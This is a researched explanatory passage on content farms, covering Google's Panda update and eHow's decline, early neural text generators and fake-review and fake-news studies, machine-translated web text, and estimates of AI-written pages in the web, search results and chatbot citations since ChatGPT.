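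Techdirt's *As Expected, Google's Changes Are Bleeding Demand Media & Other Content Farms* argued that people were really complaining about Google, since the web had always been full of rubbish and it did little harm as long as search engines kept it out of sight. The argument fits the roast chicken example well, because a better recipe existed and Bing found it. It fits less well where the cheap article is the only one on its subject, because a search engine then has nothing better to promote.

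### Panda

Google announced a large change to its search rankings on 24 February 2011, in *Finding more high-quality sites in search*. The change, later known as Panda, noticeably affected 11.8% of searches in the United States. Google wanted to demote sites that copied from others or were "just not very useful", and to promote sites with original research and reporting. In the WNYC interview *Matt Cutts, Head of Google's Web Spam Team*, Cutts spoke of "shallow content".

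The announcement gave few details of how Google had trained the system to recognise such sites, but it described a check on the results. A week earlier, Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their search results. Although Panda didn't use these choices, it acted on 84% of the several dozen sites that users had blocked most. This is good evidence that Panda caught many sites people disliked, but it doesn't show how many good sites Panda also demoted.

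eHow was the obvious target, yet it gained at first. Sistrix, a firm that tracks search rankings, found that eHow appeared more prominently and for more searches than before, according to Search Engine Land's *Panda Update*. Google never explained this. One plausible reason is that eHow's articles were original in the narrow sense that they passed a plagiarism check, so a system that looked partly for copying would have had less against them. Rankings are also relative. When Panda pushed other sites down, those it spared moved up.

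On 11 April, Google extended Panda to English-language searches worldwide in a second round of changes. Google (2011) said it was now using data on blocked sites in some "high-confidence situations" and reaching further into the "long tail" of low-quality sites. The new signals affected only about 2% of American searches. This time eHow fell by 66% in Sistrix's index.

Panda used data on which sites users blocked, which made it harder to defeat with better writing alone. A writer can learn to satisfy a plagiarism checker or a keyword target, but a site that disappoints many visitors will still get blocked, however fluent its articles are. It also didn't matter whether a person or a program had written the articles, a principle Google stated openly in its 2024 rules.

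### How far eHow fell

Demand Media rejected the 66% figure. Adweek's *Demand Media* quotes its statement that outside reports had "significantly overstated" the effect on eHow's traffic, and the company said its search referrals had fallen 20%. Techdirt cited a fall of nearly 40% in Google traffic to Demand's content, and larger falls for other content farms, of 78% at Mahalo, 61% at Associated Content and 51% at Examiner.com.

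Sistrix's index reflects how high eHow ranks for a selection of searches, while the referral estimates measure actual visits. A site with millions of articles on obscure subjects gets much of its traffic from searches outside that selection, so its visits could fall by much less than its index.

The measurement firm comScore counted 70.5 million American visitors to eHow in March 2011 and just over 48 million in January 2012, a fall of 32%. About 54% of eHow's page views in 2011 came from Google searches. If the share was similar before April, losing 20% of those visits would have cut eHow's page views by about 11%, and losing 66% would have cut them by about 36%. The fall in visitors doesn't prove that Sistrix was right about April, because Google made further changes during 2011 and visitors aren't the same as page views. But the loss over the year was far larger than the company's figure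 suggested.

Demand Media as a whole kept growing in 2011, and its content revenue rose by 34%. This was partly because eHow did well early in the year and most of the damage came in the second half. The company's other sites and advertising also helped.

Panda hurt eHow so much because it reduced visitors to articles Demand had already paid for. For the invented content farm that kept $1,000 of its $7,000 revenue, a 20% fall in visitors would turn the profit into a $400 loss. If its text cost $50 instead of $5,000, it would still make $4,550 after the same fall, and $1,330 after a 66% fall. A farm with nearly free text may therefore survive a demotion that could put a farm that pays people for every article out of business.

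### Sites that Panda hit by mistake

Panda also demoted sites that had little in common with eHow. Search Engine Land reported with surprise that the sites demoted in April included a well-regarded one that parents used for information about schools. 9to5Google's *Google explains what its Panda algorithm is looking for* reported that some smaller sites, including ones with many advertisements, had trouble ranking high in the results. Google published advice for owners of affected sites, but few seem to have recovered quickly. Aaron Wall, a search marketer, wrote in October 2011, more than half a year after the launch, that there were few documented recoveries and that some recovered sites had since fallen again.

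Wall (2011), in *Panda 2.5...and Youtube Wins Again*, argued that small publishers could hardly invest in improving their sites with so much uncertainty. He made his living from search marketing, and nobody has published a count of the legitimate sites affected, so the scale of the harm is unclear. Changes that noticeably affect more than a tenth of searches can harm many honest sites even if the error rate is low. In August 2011, Google extended Panda to other languages, where it typically affected 6 to 9% of searches, according to Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011).

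Wall also suspected that Google's own business had gained. He thought content farms were switching from articles to video, nearly all of it on YouTube, which Google owned. In late 2011, Demand did sign a deal to make premium videos for YouTube. But Google also sold many of the advertisements on eHow, so it lost some income by sending the site fewer visitors.

### Demand Media after Panda

According to Fortune, Demand Media responded by cutting new assignments for eHow by more than half. It also removed some old articles, which led to a $5.9 million charge. The company told investors to expect fewer short articles, more video and longer pieces, and possibly higher costs per piece. Its writers cost no more than before, but fewer of their short articles would bring in enough visitors.

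The change of approach didn't bring eHow's audience back. Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* reports that the site had 46.3 million American visitors in September 2013 and that Rosenblatt resigned abruptly. The September figure was only slightly below the one for January 2012, so most of the fall since March 2011 had come in the first ten months. By February 2014 the audience had dropped sharply again, to less than half its size before the April round of Panda. Demand Media's *Form 10-K* for 2013 puts it at about 30 million.

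By then the company had bought Society6, an online marketplace where artists sold prints and phone cases, and had begun charging eHow users for live advice from experts. It was also preparing to separate its domain name business from its websites. eHow was still the 28th largest site in the United States.

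## Neural text generators and machine translation before ChatGPT

A Markov generator chooses each word by looking at the last one, two or three, so its text soon wanders off the subject. A neural language model also writes one small piece at a time, but it can use much more of what came before. It gives a text of n pieces the probability

p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of the next piece of text given all the earlier pieces. A neural network calculates these probabilities using millions of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts real text well. A model that starts a paragraph about a car loan can therefore stay on the subject for several sentences without copying from its training text.

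From 2017, researchers warned that neural text generators would make fake reviews, fake news and spam cheap. There is little evidence of abuse before ChatGPT. Machine translation caused less alarm, although website owners were already using it to publish text on a very large scale.

### Fake restaurant reviews

In *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to write reviews. They chose this form because reviews are short and cover few subjects, so a generator doesn't have to make sense for long. Training on 617,000 five-star Yelp reviews took about 72 hours on a computer with one graphics card. The network wrote one character at a time, and another program then replaced the food words with ones from reviews of the target restaurant, so that praise for a Japanese restaurant could become praise for an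 Italian one.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the text is. The network gives each possible next character k a score oₖ and chooses it with probability

P(k) = e^(oₖ/T) / Σⱼ e^(oⱼ/T)

where T is the temperature. If only two characters are possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the network picks the first 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5 and nearly always at 0.1. One review written at 0.1 praised the food as "always great" twice in five sentences. Higher temperatures produced more variety and more spelling mistakes.

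Yao and colleagues asked people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to mark the fakes among 20 reviews of a restaurant, of which zero to five were machine-written. The most convincing fakes were generated at a temperature of 0.7. Readers caught 16.2% of these, and only 40.6% of the reviews they marked were machine-written. Since about one review in eight was fake, they must have marked about 3.4% of the real ones, so they could tell the difference to some extent. In a second survey, readers rated the machine-written reviews they had taken for real at 3.15 out of 5 for usefulness, compared with 3.28 for real reviews.

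A conventional filter also did badly. Yao and colleagues trained it on 77 features of style and content, using reviews that Yelp had filtered out as suspicious. It caught 58% of the machine-written reviews generated at the highest temperature, but more than four-fifths of the reviews it flagged were real.

Their own defence worked much better. It trains one neural network on known machine-written reviews and another on real ones, then checks which assigns a higher probability to a new review. Its F-measure was 0.98 with 120,000 known fakes in the training data and 0.80 with 1,000. Requiring reviews to be at least 300 characters long raised the 0.80 to 0.86. An attacker could train a bigger generator, but doubling the size of the largest one the researchers had used for the attack lowered the detection score by only 2.7% and made training take more than five times as long. They concluded that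 evasion would be too expensive for most attackers. That conclusion depended on attackers having to train their own models, but two years later they could download a much larger one for free.

The study found that a Yelp review cost $19.60 on average in 20 offers on a forum for search spammers, although earlier research had found prices of $1 to $10. The average review in the training data was 483 characters long, or fewer than 100 words, while freelance writers charged about $3 for 500 words. Most of the $19.60 was therefore probably for something other than writing, such as an established account that Yelp's filter would trust. Yao and colleagues showed that a machine could write a convincing review, but their experiment left out accounts, posting dates and IP addresses.

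Later researchers simplified the method. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) describes giving a language model a whole real review, having it write many similar ones, and discarding those that don't express the desired opinion.

### Grover, a generator and detector of fake news

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) introduced Grover, a model that writes news articles. The user supplies some details, such as a headline, a date and the name of a website, and Grover writes the rest. Other large models of the time could continue a text fluently but were hard to control. Grover's largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. Training it took two weeks and cost $25,000 in rented computing, and collecting the news articles cost another $10,000.

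Crowd workers rated how trustworthy the articles seemed on a scale of 1 to 3. Human-written propaganda articles averaged 2.19, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. For ordinary news, however, Grover's articles scored below the human-written ones. The workers were judging whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is mostly a matter of style. The experiment didn't test whether the articles changed anyone's mind.

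For detection, Zellers and colleagues gave each detector 5,000 articles by Grover and 5,000 by people, then tested it on new articles, half of each kind. The best existing detectors reached 73% accuracy. Grover itself, adapted to classify articles, reached 92%. The result depended heavily on whether the detector was as large as the generator:

| Size of the Grover detector | Accuracy against the 1.5-billion-parameter generator | Against the 355-million one | Against the 124-million one |
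|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 91.6% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| 355 million | 79.5% | 91.0% | 98.7% |
| 124 million | 71.3% | 79.4% | 90.0% |

Detection accuracy also depended on having enough examples of the generator's output. With only 16 to 256 articles from the largest generator, plus thousands from the next largest, accuracy was about 78%.

Grover's detector works partly because most generators select only from the most likely words, for example those that together make up 96% of the probability. This restriction prevents very unlikely words, which can send the rest of the text off course. Suppose a human writer uses a word from the other 4% about once every 25 words. The chance that a human text of n words contains none of them is then 0.96ⁿ, which is 44% for 20 words, 1.7% for 100 and about one in 700 million for 500. A detector that calculates nearly the same probabilities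 as the generator can detect their absence. But the method needs a long text, and a spam comment is often no longer than 20 words.

Zellers and colleagues argued that researchers should release generators, because defenders would otherwise lack the best detectors.

### GPT-2 as a forecast

Three months before Grover, the AI company OpenAI had been more cautious with GPT-2, a general text generator that also had 1.5 billion parameters. In February, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would release only a much smaller version because it was worried about malicious use, including misleading news articles, impersonation, faked social media posts, spam, and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

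OpenAI said what people could do with such models, but did not forecast how many would do it or by when. AI researchers disagreed about the decision from the start. Some considered it a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019).

OpenAI then released larger versions in May, August and November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explains that OpenAI staggered the releases to have time to study the risks of each version before releasing the next. The full model, released in November, produced text that was only slightly more convincing than the August version's. In a survey by Cornell University researchers, people gave the May version a credibility score of 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and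 the full model 6.91.

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The company had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or cases. Six months later, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, gave a similar account. People had talked a lot about misuse after GPT-2 first appeared, but there was less experimentation and there were "no successful deployments". The amount of talk followed press coverage.

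Brown and colleagues also wrote that OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring forums and chat groups where people discuss disinformation, malware and computer fraud. Because state-backed groups don't plan operations in the open, OpenAI consulted professional threat analysts about them. The analysts had noticed no change since GPT-2's release.

These methods would miss a great deal. Monitoring forums wouldn't reveal spammers who didn't discuss new tools there, and OpenAI had no record of what people wrote with GPT-2 because it runs on the user's own computer. The company acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat. Brown and colleagues also didn't mention search marketing forums, where spammers had exchanged advice about spinning.

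That was a significant gap, because companies openly sold neural text to search marketers, the same trade that had bought spinners and $3 articles. For *Deepfake Text Detection* (2022), researchers collected articles from three such services, AI-Writer, ArticleForge and Kafkai. Kafkai offered articles in 25 categories and told the researchers that it used OpenAI's models, including GPT-2, after training them further on millions of articles. Not all of Kafkai's customers were spammers, and the study doesn't give the number of articles they published or the date Kafkai adopted GPT-2.

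Judging the text itself wouldn't have filled the gap. OpenAI's best detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, which the company considered too inaccurate to use alone. If one text in 100 is machine-written, a detector that is right about 95% of machine-written texts and 95% of human ones will correctly flag 95 texts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495. Only 16% of its warnings would be right, compared with 91% at 99.9% accuracy. In August 2019 OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.99%, and had found that further training of the generator made detection harder. It recommended also using human judgement and metadata, such as who posted a text and when.

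### GPT-3 in spam and marketing copy

OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020 as a paid service running on its own servers, so it could see what customers did. The model had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues estimated that generating 100 pages used about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost a few cents. Freelancers charging $3 for 500 words would have charged about $300 for the same number of pages, although electricity is only part of the cost of running a model.

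OpenAI at first admitted GPT-3 customers from a waiting list, reviewed what they planned to do and limited how much text they could generate. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had nevertheless caught and stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mainly for political disinformation and had not expected some other misuses to be so common, including spam for dubious medical products. Email spammers had already been advertising pills for two decades.

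OpenAI had also limited the length of each text because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. In a trial, these limits had little effect on how often customers broke the rules. The company came to think that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater danger.

The 2019 warning about spam came true within about three years, with a much better model. The extent is unclear because OpenAI didn't publish the number of spam messages, the share of customers involved or whether the messages reached anyone. In 2022 it was still looking for ways to share such statistics.

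Legitimate marketing uses of text generators were easier to find. OpenAI reported "massive productivity improvements" in tasks such as copywriting, and said these had sometimes led to people losing their jobs. Content farms need the same kind of text, and OpenAI warned that fully automating copywriting could be good for those who publish it but bad for everyone who has to search through the results.

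### Why there were so few known cases

Restricted access can't explain much of GPT-2's record. OpenAI withheld the full model for only nine months, and in that time it spoke to more than five groups that had built their own versions. The August release was nearly as convincing as the full model, yet Brown and colleagues knew of no successful misuse by May 2020. But nobody could download GPT-3, and its waiting list and reviews may well have kept some spammers out.

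People without technical skills had trouble setting up the software, but from May 2019 anyone could try the released versions of GPT-2 on the website TalkToTransformer.com. Producing thousands of articles on a chosen subject took more work, which services like Kafkai did for their customers.

The models' unreliability was a more serious problem. OpenAI said in February 2019 that GPT-2 produced reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects and did much worse on technical ones. Brown and colleagues pointed out that even a social media bot that makes sense 99% of the time needs a person to catch the remaining 1%. Musser calculated that a propagandist would still have saved money if only half the drafts were usable. In the middle of his ranges, a usable post would cost about 14 cents, compared with 36 cents for one written by hand. But a reasonable paragraph isn't necessarily usable,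 because a spammer has to sell a particular product and it was hard to control what GPT-2 wrote.

If unreliability was the main obstacle, the first buyers should have been those who cared least about readers. The limited evidence fits this, since the known commercial customers were search marketers, who often need text only for search engines. Few other uses of GPT-2 on a real target are on record, apart from an experiment in which a student submitted comments generated by GPT-2 to a government consultation.

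Email spammers had little interest in neural text because they already had cheap alternatives. Storm's pharmacy campaign had needed only ten message bodies, so free text would have saved its operators almost nothing. The threat analysts OpenAI consulted made a similar point about state-backed groups, saying that nobody had convincingly shown language models to be much better than existing ways of producing text. This explanation is weaker for link spammers and content farms. Even at $3 each, articles were a large part of their costs, so they had good reason to buy neural text if search engines accepted it.

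There may also have been more misuse that nobody saw. Known cases rose from none with GPT-2 to hundreds with GPT-3, but the new model also wrote better, customers could use it without setting anything up, and OpenAI could read what they generated. The figures therefore can't show how much misuse grew, or whether better text or easier access was responsible.

### Google's translation service

Website owners had been able to use machine translation much earlier. Free services had been online since late 1997, and by 2011 Google offered a free API that let other programs send text to Google Translate and receive the translation. Anyone who owned an article could use it to translate the article into dozens of languages. Unlike GPT-2's output, a translation program's output stays on the assigned subject automatically, because the original article determines the content.

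In May 2011 Google announced that it would close its Translate API. Feldman's *Spring cleaning for some of our APIs* listed it among several older services that Google was retiring. On the service's own page, Google was more specific and blamed the "substantial economic burden caused by extensive abuse", as quoted in Blogs.Harvard's *Google to cancel Translate API* (2011). Google would limit daily requests and shut the API down on 1 December.

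After developers complained, Google promised a paid version instead, but The Longest Now's *Google plans paid version of Translate API* (2011) noted that it still hadn't explained what the abuse was. *An “Economic Burden” Google Can No Longer Bear?* (2011) passed on, as a rumour, the journalist James Fallows's explanation that spam bloggers were filling the web with bad translations, which in turn made Google's translations worse. Languagehat's *Machine Translation Foils Google* quotes Fallows on how this happens. Translation software learned by comparing huge numbers of texts that existed in two languages, so if many of those texts were machine translations, the software learned from its own mistakes.

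The story is plausible, but Google mentioned only cost in its notice, and a heavily used free service is expensive to run whatever people do with the results. Charging for the service dealt with the cost directly, but would have discouraged spammers only if the translations were worth less to them than the price.

According to API Evangelist's *Paid Version of Google Translate API* (2011), Google charged $20 per million characters for its translation API, or about 5 cents for a 500-word page, with a limit of 50 million characters (about 20,000 pages) a month. At the 1.3 cents per page view that Demand Media earned in 2010, four views would have paid for a translation, although advertisers may pay much less for readers in smaller languages. The API had been free, so this was a rare case of text becoming more expensive, but nobody seems to have measured whether the number of translated spam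 pages fell.

Google also considered automatically translated pages spam in its search results. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Own Content Farm* reports that pages from Google Translate had nevertheless got into the search index, and that Google blocked them after someone pointed this out.

### How much of the web is machine-translated

Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, measured the result using web pages collected between December 2017 and February 2020, so none of the text came from ChatGPT. Earlier researchers had used software to convert each sentence on these pages into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then paired sentences in different languages whose numbers were very similar, since these are probably translations of each other. Thompson and colleagues joined the pairs into groups, so an English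 sentence paired with one in Spanish and another in Portuguese would form a group of three. The groups contained 6.4 billion different sentences in 90 languages.

The study's evidence for machine translation is that the more languages a sentence appeared in, the worse its translations were, according to software that estimates translation quality. This pattern held for all eight language combinations the researchers tested. The study doesn't try to identify which individual sentences were machine translated.

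| Number of languages the sentence appears in | Share of all translated sentences | Average quality score | Length of the English sentences, in characters | Share of English sentences that were conversation or opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 | 22.5% |
| 3 to 4 | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 | 29.9% |
| 5 to 7 | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 | 33.3% |
| 8 or more | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 | 40.1% |

Human translators are expensive, so few people would pay them for poor translations of trivial sentences into eight languages. Machine translation is the most likely explanation, at least for the bottom rows of the table.

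The last three rows add up to 57.1%, the share of translated sentences that appeared in three or more languages. This percentage covers only translated sentences, not the whole web. In the full collection, only 9.4% of English sentences and 17.5% of French sentences had a translation in any other language. Those figures include originals and human translations, so the machine-translated share must be lower.

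Smaller languages were affected much more. Translated sentences in the ten languages with the most text appeared in an average of 4.0 languages, compared with 8.6 for those in the ten languages with the least text. Thompson and colleagues concluded that machine translations make up a large part of all web content in the smaller languages for which machine translation is available. However, they had no total sentence count for the 36 smallest of the 90 languages, so they couldn't calculate what share of the sentences in those languages had translations. The collection may also overrepresent translations, because the program that gathered the pages followed links, and pages often link to their own versions in other languages.

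Thompson and colleagues searched online for 100 of the English conversation and opinion sentences that appeared in many languages. Most came from articles that needed little or no expertise to write, on subjects like how to be taken more seriously at work or six tips for new boat owners. The English showed no signs of being a translation. They inferred that someone had written cheap articles in English to earn advertising money, then had software translate them into many languages for the same reason.

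The inference is reasonable, since eHow had made money from very similar articles. But the researchers looked at only 100 sentences on one type of subject, and they had no data on who owned the sites, what their advertisements earned or how many people visited them. Many website owners also install plug-ins that translate their pages automatically. Another research group told Thompson and colleagues that removing the output of common plug-ins eliminated most of the translated text it had collected in smaller languages. A shop that uses such a plug-in to serve foreign customers would look much the same in this data as a content farm.

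## Content farms since ChatGPT

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, anyone could get an article in normal English on almost any subject in a few seconds. Content farms had been paying people to write such articles, so they stood to save far more than email spammers did. AI-written pages have since become a large part of the web. They have also reached search results, news feeds and chatbot answers, though they seem to make up a smaller share there than among newly published articles.

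### What a machine-written article costs

AI companies charge for text by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A 500-word article is about 670 tokens, so generating one at $10 per million tokens would cost about 0.7 cents.

A real project cost somewhat more. To test a detector of machine-written websites, *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) generated 1,172 sites of about 15 pages each on a budget of $300, or at most 1.7 cents a page. It used eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each page took two requests, one to describe an existing page and one to write a new page from the description.

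Freelancers charged about $3 for an article around 2010, roughly 175 times what it costs to generate one with a language model. Language models have made readable text almost as cheap as spun text, which cost 0.3 to 1 cent per article, but they haven't made the cheapest text any cheaper.

An editor who earned $6 an hour and spent five minutes on each article would add 50 cents to its cost, but some farms clearly skip editing. On one site that He and Govindan found, every car-maintenance guide began with stray formatting code, almost certainly left over from a chatbot's reply.

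Text is now a small part of the cost of a new site. At He and Govindan's prices, the text for 15 pages costs about 26 cents, while several AI website builders charge $20 to $120 per site for their paid plans. An analyst at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, created an AI content farm for $100, according to NewsGuard's *Watch Out*.

### Counting AI content farms

NewsGuard has been counting AI-written news sites since spring 2023, when it found 49 in seven languages (iTnews, *AI powering clickbait news sites*). Within weeks the count had risen to 125 (MediaPost, *AI-Generated News Sites More Than Double*), and it later reached 966 (The Decoder, *NewsGuard identifies nearly 1,000 unreliable AI bot websites in 16 languages*). In March 2026 the total was 3,006 and growing by 300 to 500 sites a month, according to NewsGuard (2026).

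The company also said that its total had more than doubled in a year. If the total slightly more than doubled to reach 3,006 sites, it grew by about 130 a month on average, so the recent rate was two to four times that average.

Some of that acceleration probably comes from better detection. In 2023 NewsGuard's analysts used search engines and a media monitoring service to look for phrases that chatbots often produce, then checked the sites with text classification software, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. This method mainly finds careless operators, such as those who publish a chatbot's error message in an article. The system NewsGuard announced in March 2026 uses AI-text detection software from Pangram Labs to flag sites with a substantial amount of AI text, and analysts then remove the false positives. The system can find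 farms that leave no such phrases, including some that may have been running unnoticed for years.

NewsGuard's list is also much narrower than the full set of AI-written sites. According to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues in *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a site qualifies only if it publishes AI text without much human oversight, doesn't disclose this, and looks as if people wrote it. Not every site on the list is a business. NewsGuard linked 358 sites, about 12% of the list, to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation.

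Jordaan (2026), in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites*, reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified over 15,000 such sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. Fewer than 300 operators run most of the sites he identified.

### How much of the web AI has written

Several research groups have estimated the AI-written share of the web from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that takes a snapshot of the public web about once a month. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in many languages from 71 snapshots. It estimates that about 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

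These figures are corrections of what the detectors reported. If a detector catches a proportion S of AI-written pages and wrongly flags a proportion E of human-written ones, then the share it flags is

f = πS + (1 − π)E

where π is the true share of AI-written pages. Solving for π gives

π = (f − E) / (S − E)

The main detector, a free model from Pangram, caught about 72.5% of AI-written English texts in tests. It also flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when hardly any AI text existed. If it flags 25% of a set of English pages, the share written by AI is about 30% after correcting for both kinds of error. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this calculation, with separate error rates for different kinds of page and a second detector for English.

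Pangram's commercial detector, used to check that the early flags were mistakes, flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022. The correction is much less reliable for other languages, where the free detector caught only 36% of AI-written test texts. The tests also covered only some of the languages in the sample.

In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) at the Pew Research Center found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Visokay and colleagues used the same archive and free detector but put the share for English-only pages at 32.8% a month later.

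Bestvater and colleagues didn't correct for AI text that the detector missed, but this explains little of the gap. Their version of the detector flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it also missed 27.5% of AI-written pages, the corrected share would be only 13%. More of the gap probably comes from how the two groups prepared and judged the pages. Visokay and colleagues removed menus and other standard text, left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text (about 42% of the archive), and used detector settings that flagged pages more readily. No one has a large set of recent web pages whose authorship is known, so the best available estimate for English is a range from about a tenth to a third.

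The AI-written share is higher among new pages, since much of the web dates from before ChatGPT. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) sampled newly published English websites from the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, examined articles, including news stories, blog posts and lists. It reports that the AI-written share reached 48% two years after ChatGPT's launch and has stayed near 50% since early 2025.

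| Study | What it counted | Date | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, many languages | August 2026 | about 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, including AI-assisted ones | mid-2025 | about 35% |
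| He and Govindan | New English sites with mostly machine-written text | early 2026 | 20.9% |
| Graphite | New articles with mostly AI-written text | since early 2025 | about 50% |

Only 10 to 15% of the pages in the Pew Research Center's samples carried a publication date, and these may not be typical of the rest. The AI-generated share of the whole web can grow rapidly while the share among new articles stays at 50%, because each new batch contains a higher proportion of AI text than the pages already there.

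These studies are not fully independent. Dolezal, Bestvater, Visokay and their colleagues all used Pangram's detectors, and Graphite used them alongside two other detectors. Visokay and colleagues found that two Pangram models tended to miss the same AI-written texts. If Pangram's detectors miss text from a new language model, several estimates could be too low at once.

### The cost of detecting a machine-written site

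He and Govindan used a free detector called Binoculars instead. It measures how improbable each word is according to one language model, compared with how improbable another model's choices would be. A low score suggests that a machine wrote the text. The detector is unreliable on single pages, so they combined its scores for 15 pages from each site. This reduced the share of machine-written sites they missed from 15.2% with one page per site to 1.5%, and they wrongly flagged only 0.12% of human-written sites.

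That accuracy didn't last. In September 2026, after the website company Wix had overhauled its AI site builder, He and Govindan generated 67 sites with it, and their method missed every one. It also missed all the sites they made with several models from 2026, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In their web data, the machine-written share of new sites rose to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% in early 2026. They suspect the share fell because their method misses text from newer models, so they treat their figures as minimums.

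Pangram's commercial detector correctly identified all 660 new Wix posts and all 660 human-written pages it was tested on. But it would have cost more than $1 a site, against 0.3 cents for Binoculars. The text of a 15-page site cost about 26 cents to generate, so checking it with Pangram would cost around four times as much as writing it. A search engine could build its own detector for less, but would still have to update it for every new model.

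### Who publishes AI text

Much of this text isn't spam. Visokay and colleagues found the highest share, 27.5%, on the sites with the fewest important links to them, compared with 11.6% on the most-linked sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The least-linked sites account for about two-fifths of all pages and belong largely to small businesses, local groups and individuals. The researchers' examples from the less-linked parts of the web include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder.

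He and Govindan found a clear financial motive, such as advertising or a paid service, on 79.6% of the mostly machine-written sites in their Common Crawl sample, compared with 59.9% of the other sites. Many of the mostly machine-written sites belonged to plumbers, clinics and similar businesses that wanted text for their own pages. A plumber's AI-written advice about leaks is marketing, and it may well be accurate.

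Other sites fit the old pattern closely. Eighteen shared an account with AdSense, Google's advertising service for website owners, and together had more than 290,000 posts. Each covered one narrow subject, such as eggs, and credited every article to a fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. Another 32 had no advertisements but linked to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to raise their search rankings. Link spammers had bought spun articles for the same purpose.

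### AI text in search results

Between February and August 2025, He and Govindan collected Bing's top 20 results for each of 10,000 how-to questions taken from wikiHow article titles. At least one of the top ten results led to a mostly machine-written site for 43.8% of the questions, and at least one of the top 20 did for 63.5%.

Both figures are probably too low, because the researchers could classify only 18,169 of the 59,046 sites in the results. Of those, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. Bing ranked these sites almost as high as the others, with a median position of 12 compared with 11.

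Google's results had a similar share. eWeek's *AI Now Writes Half of the Internet, but Still Ranks Behind Humans* cites a Graphite study in which AI had written 14% of the top-ranking pages. The comparison with Bing is rough because the two studies used different searches and detectors. Top-ranking pages can also be many years old, and those from before ChatGPT couldn't have been AI-written, so the 14% isn't fairly comparable to AI's 50% share of new articles, though people often contrast the two. A fair test would compare how new AI-written and human-written articles on the same subjects rank.

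These studies measure what appears in search results, not how often people click on it. Visits are harder to measure, and the best evidence of demand is that people keep paying to put AI text on sites that search engines have already indexed. Two-thirds of the mostly machine-written sites in the Bing results had archived pages from before 2023. A third of those older sites had previously been nearly empty or inactive. One, CGS.org, had belonged to a nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, and now carried articles on topics ranging from the weather to tattoos. An old domain may still have backlinks from its previous use, which a new one would have to earn or buy.

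Many of the remaining older sites switched from human to machine writing. Among sites with a steady publishing record, the machine-written ones typically had 2.3 times as many new pages archived after ChatGPT's release as before, while other sites had only 0.7 times as many. A site that already has an audience can therefore use cheap text to expand without paying to build one from scratch.

### AI text in chatbot answers

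Chatbots that search the web give content farms another way to reach people. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked four chatbots 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the cited pages through Pangram's detector. The detector classified about 16% of the pages the researchers could read as AI-written.

| Chatbot | AI-written share of cited pages |
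|---|---|
| Copilot | 27.8% |
| Gemini | 14.7% |
| Perplexity | 9.4% |
| ChatGPT | 7.3% |

The true shares may be higher. Allaham and Diakopoulos also tested the detector on 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it missed 31% of them. But people may have written some of those articles, which would make the detector's true miss rate lower.

The chatbots all received the same questions and could draw on the same web, yet Copilot cited AI-written pages almost four times as often as ChatGPT. A chatbot's choice of sources evidently has a large effect on how much AI text people see. AI-written pages aren't necessarily wrong, and the study didn't check whether these pages made the answers less accurate.

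### Google's rule against scaled content abuse

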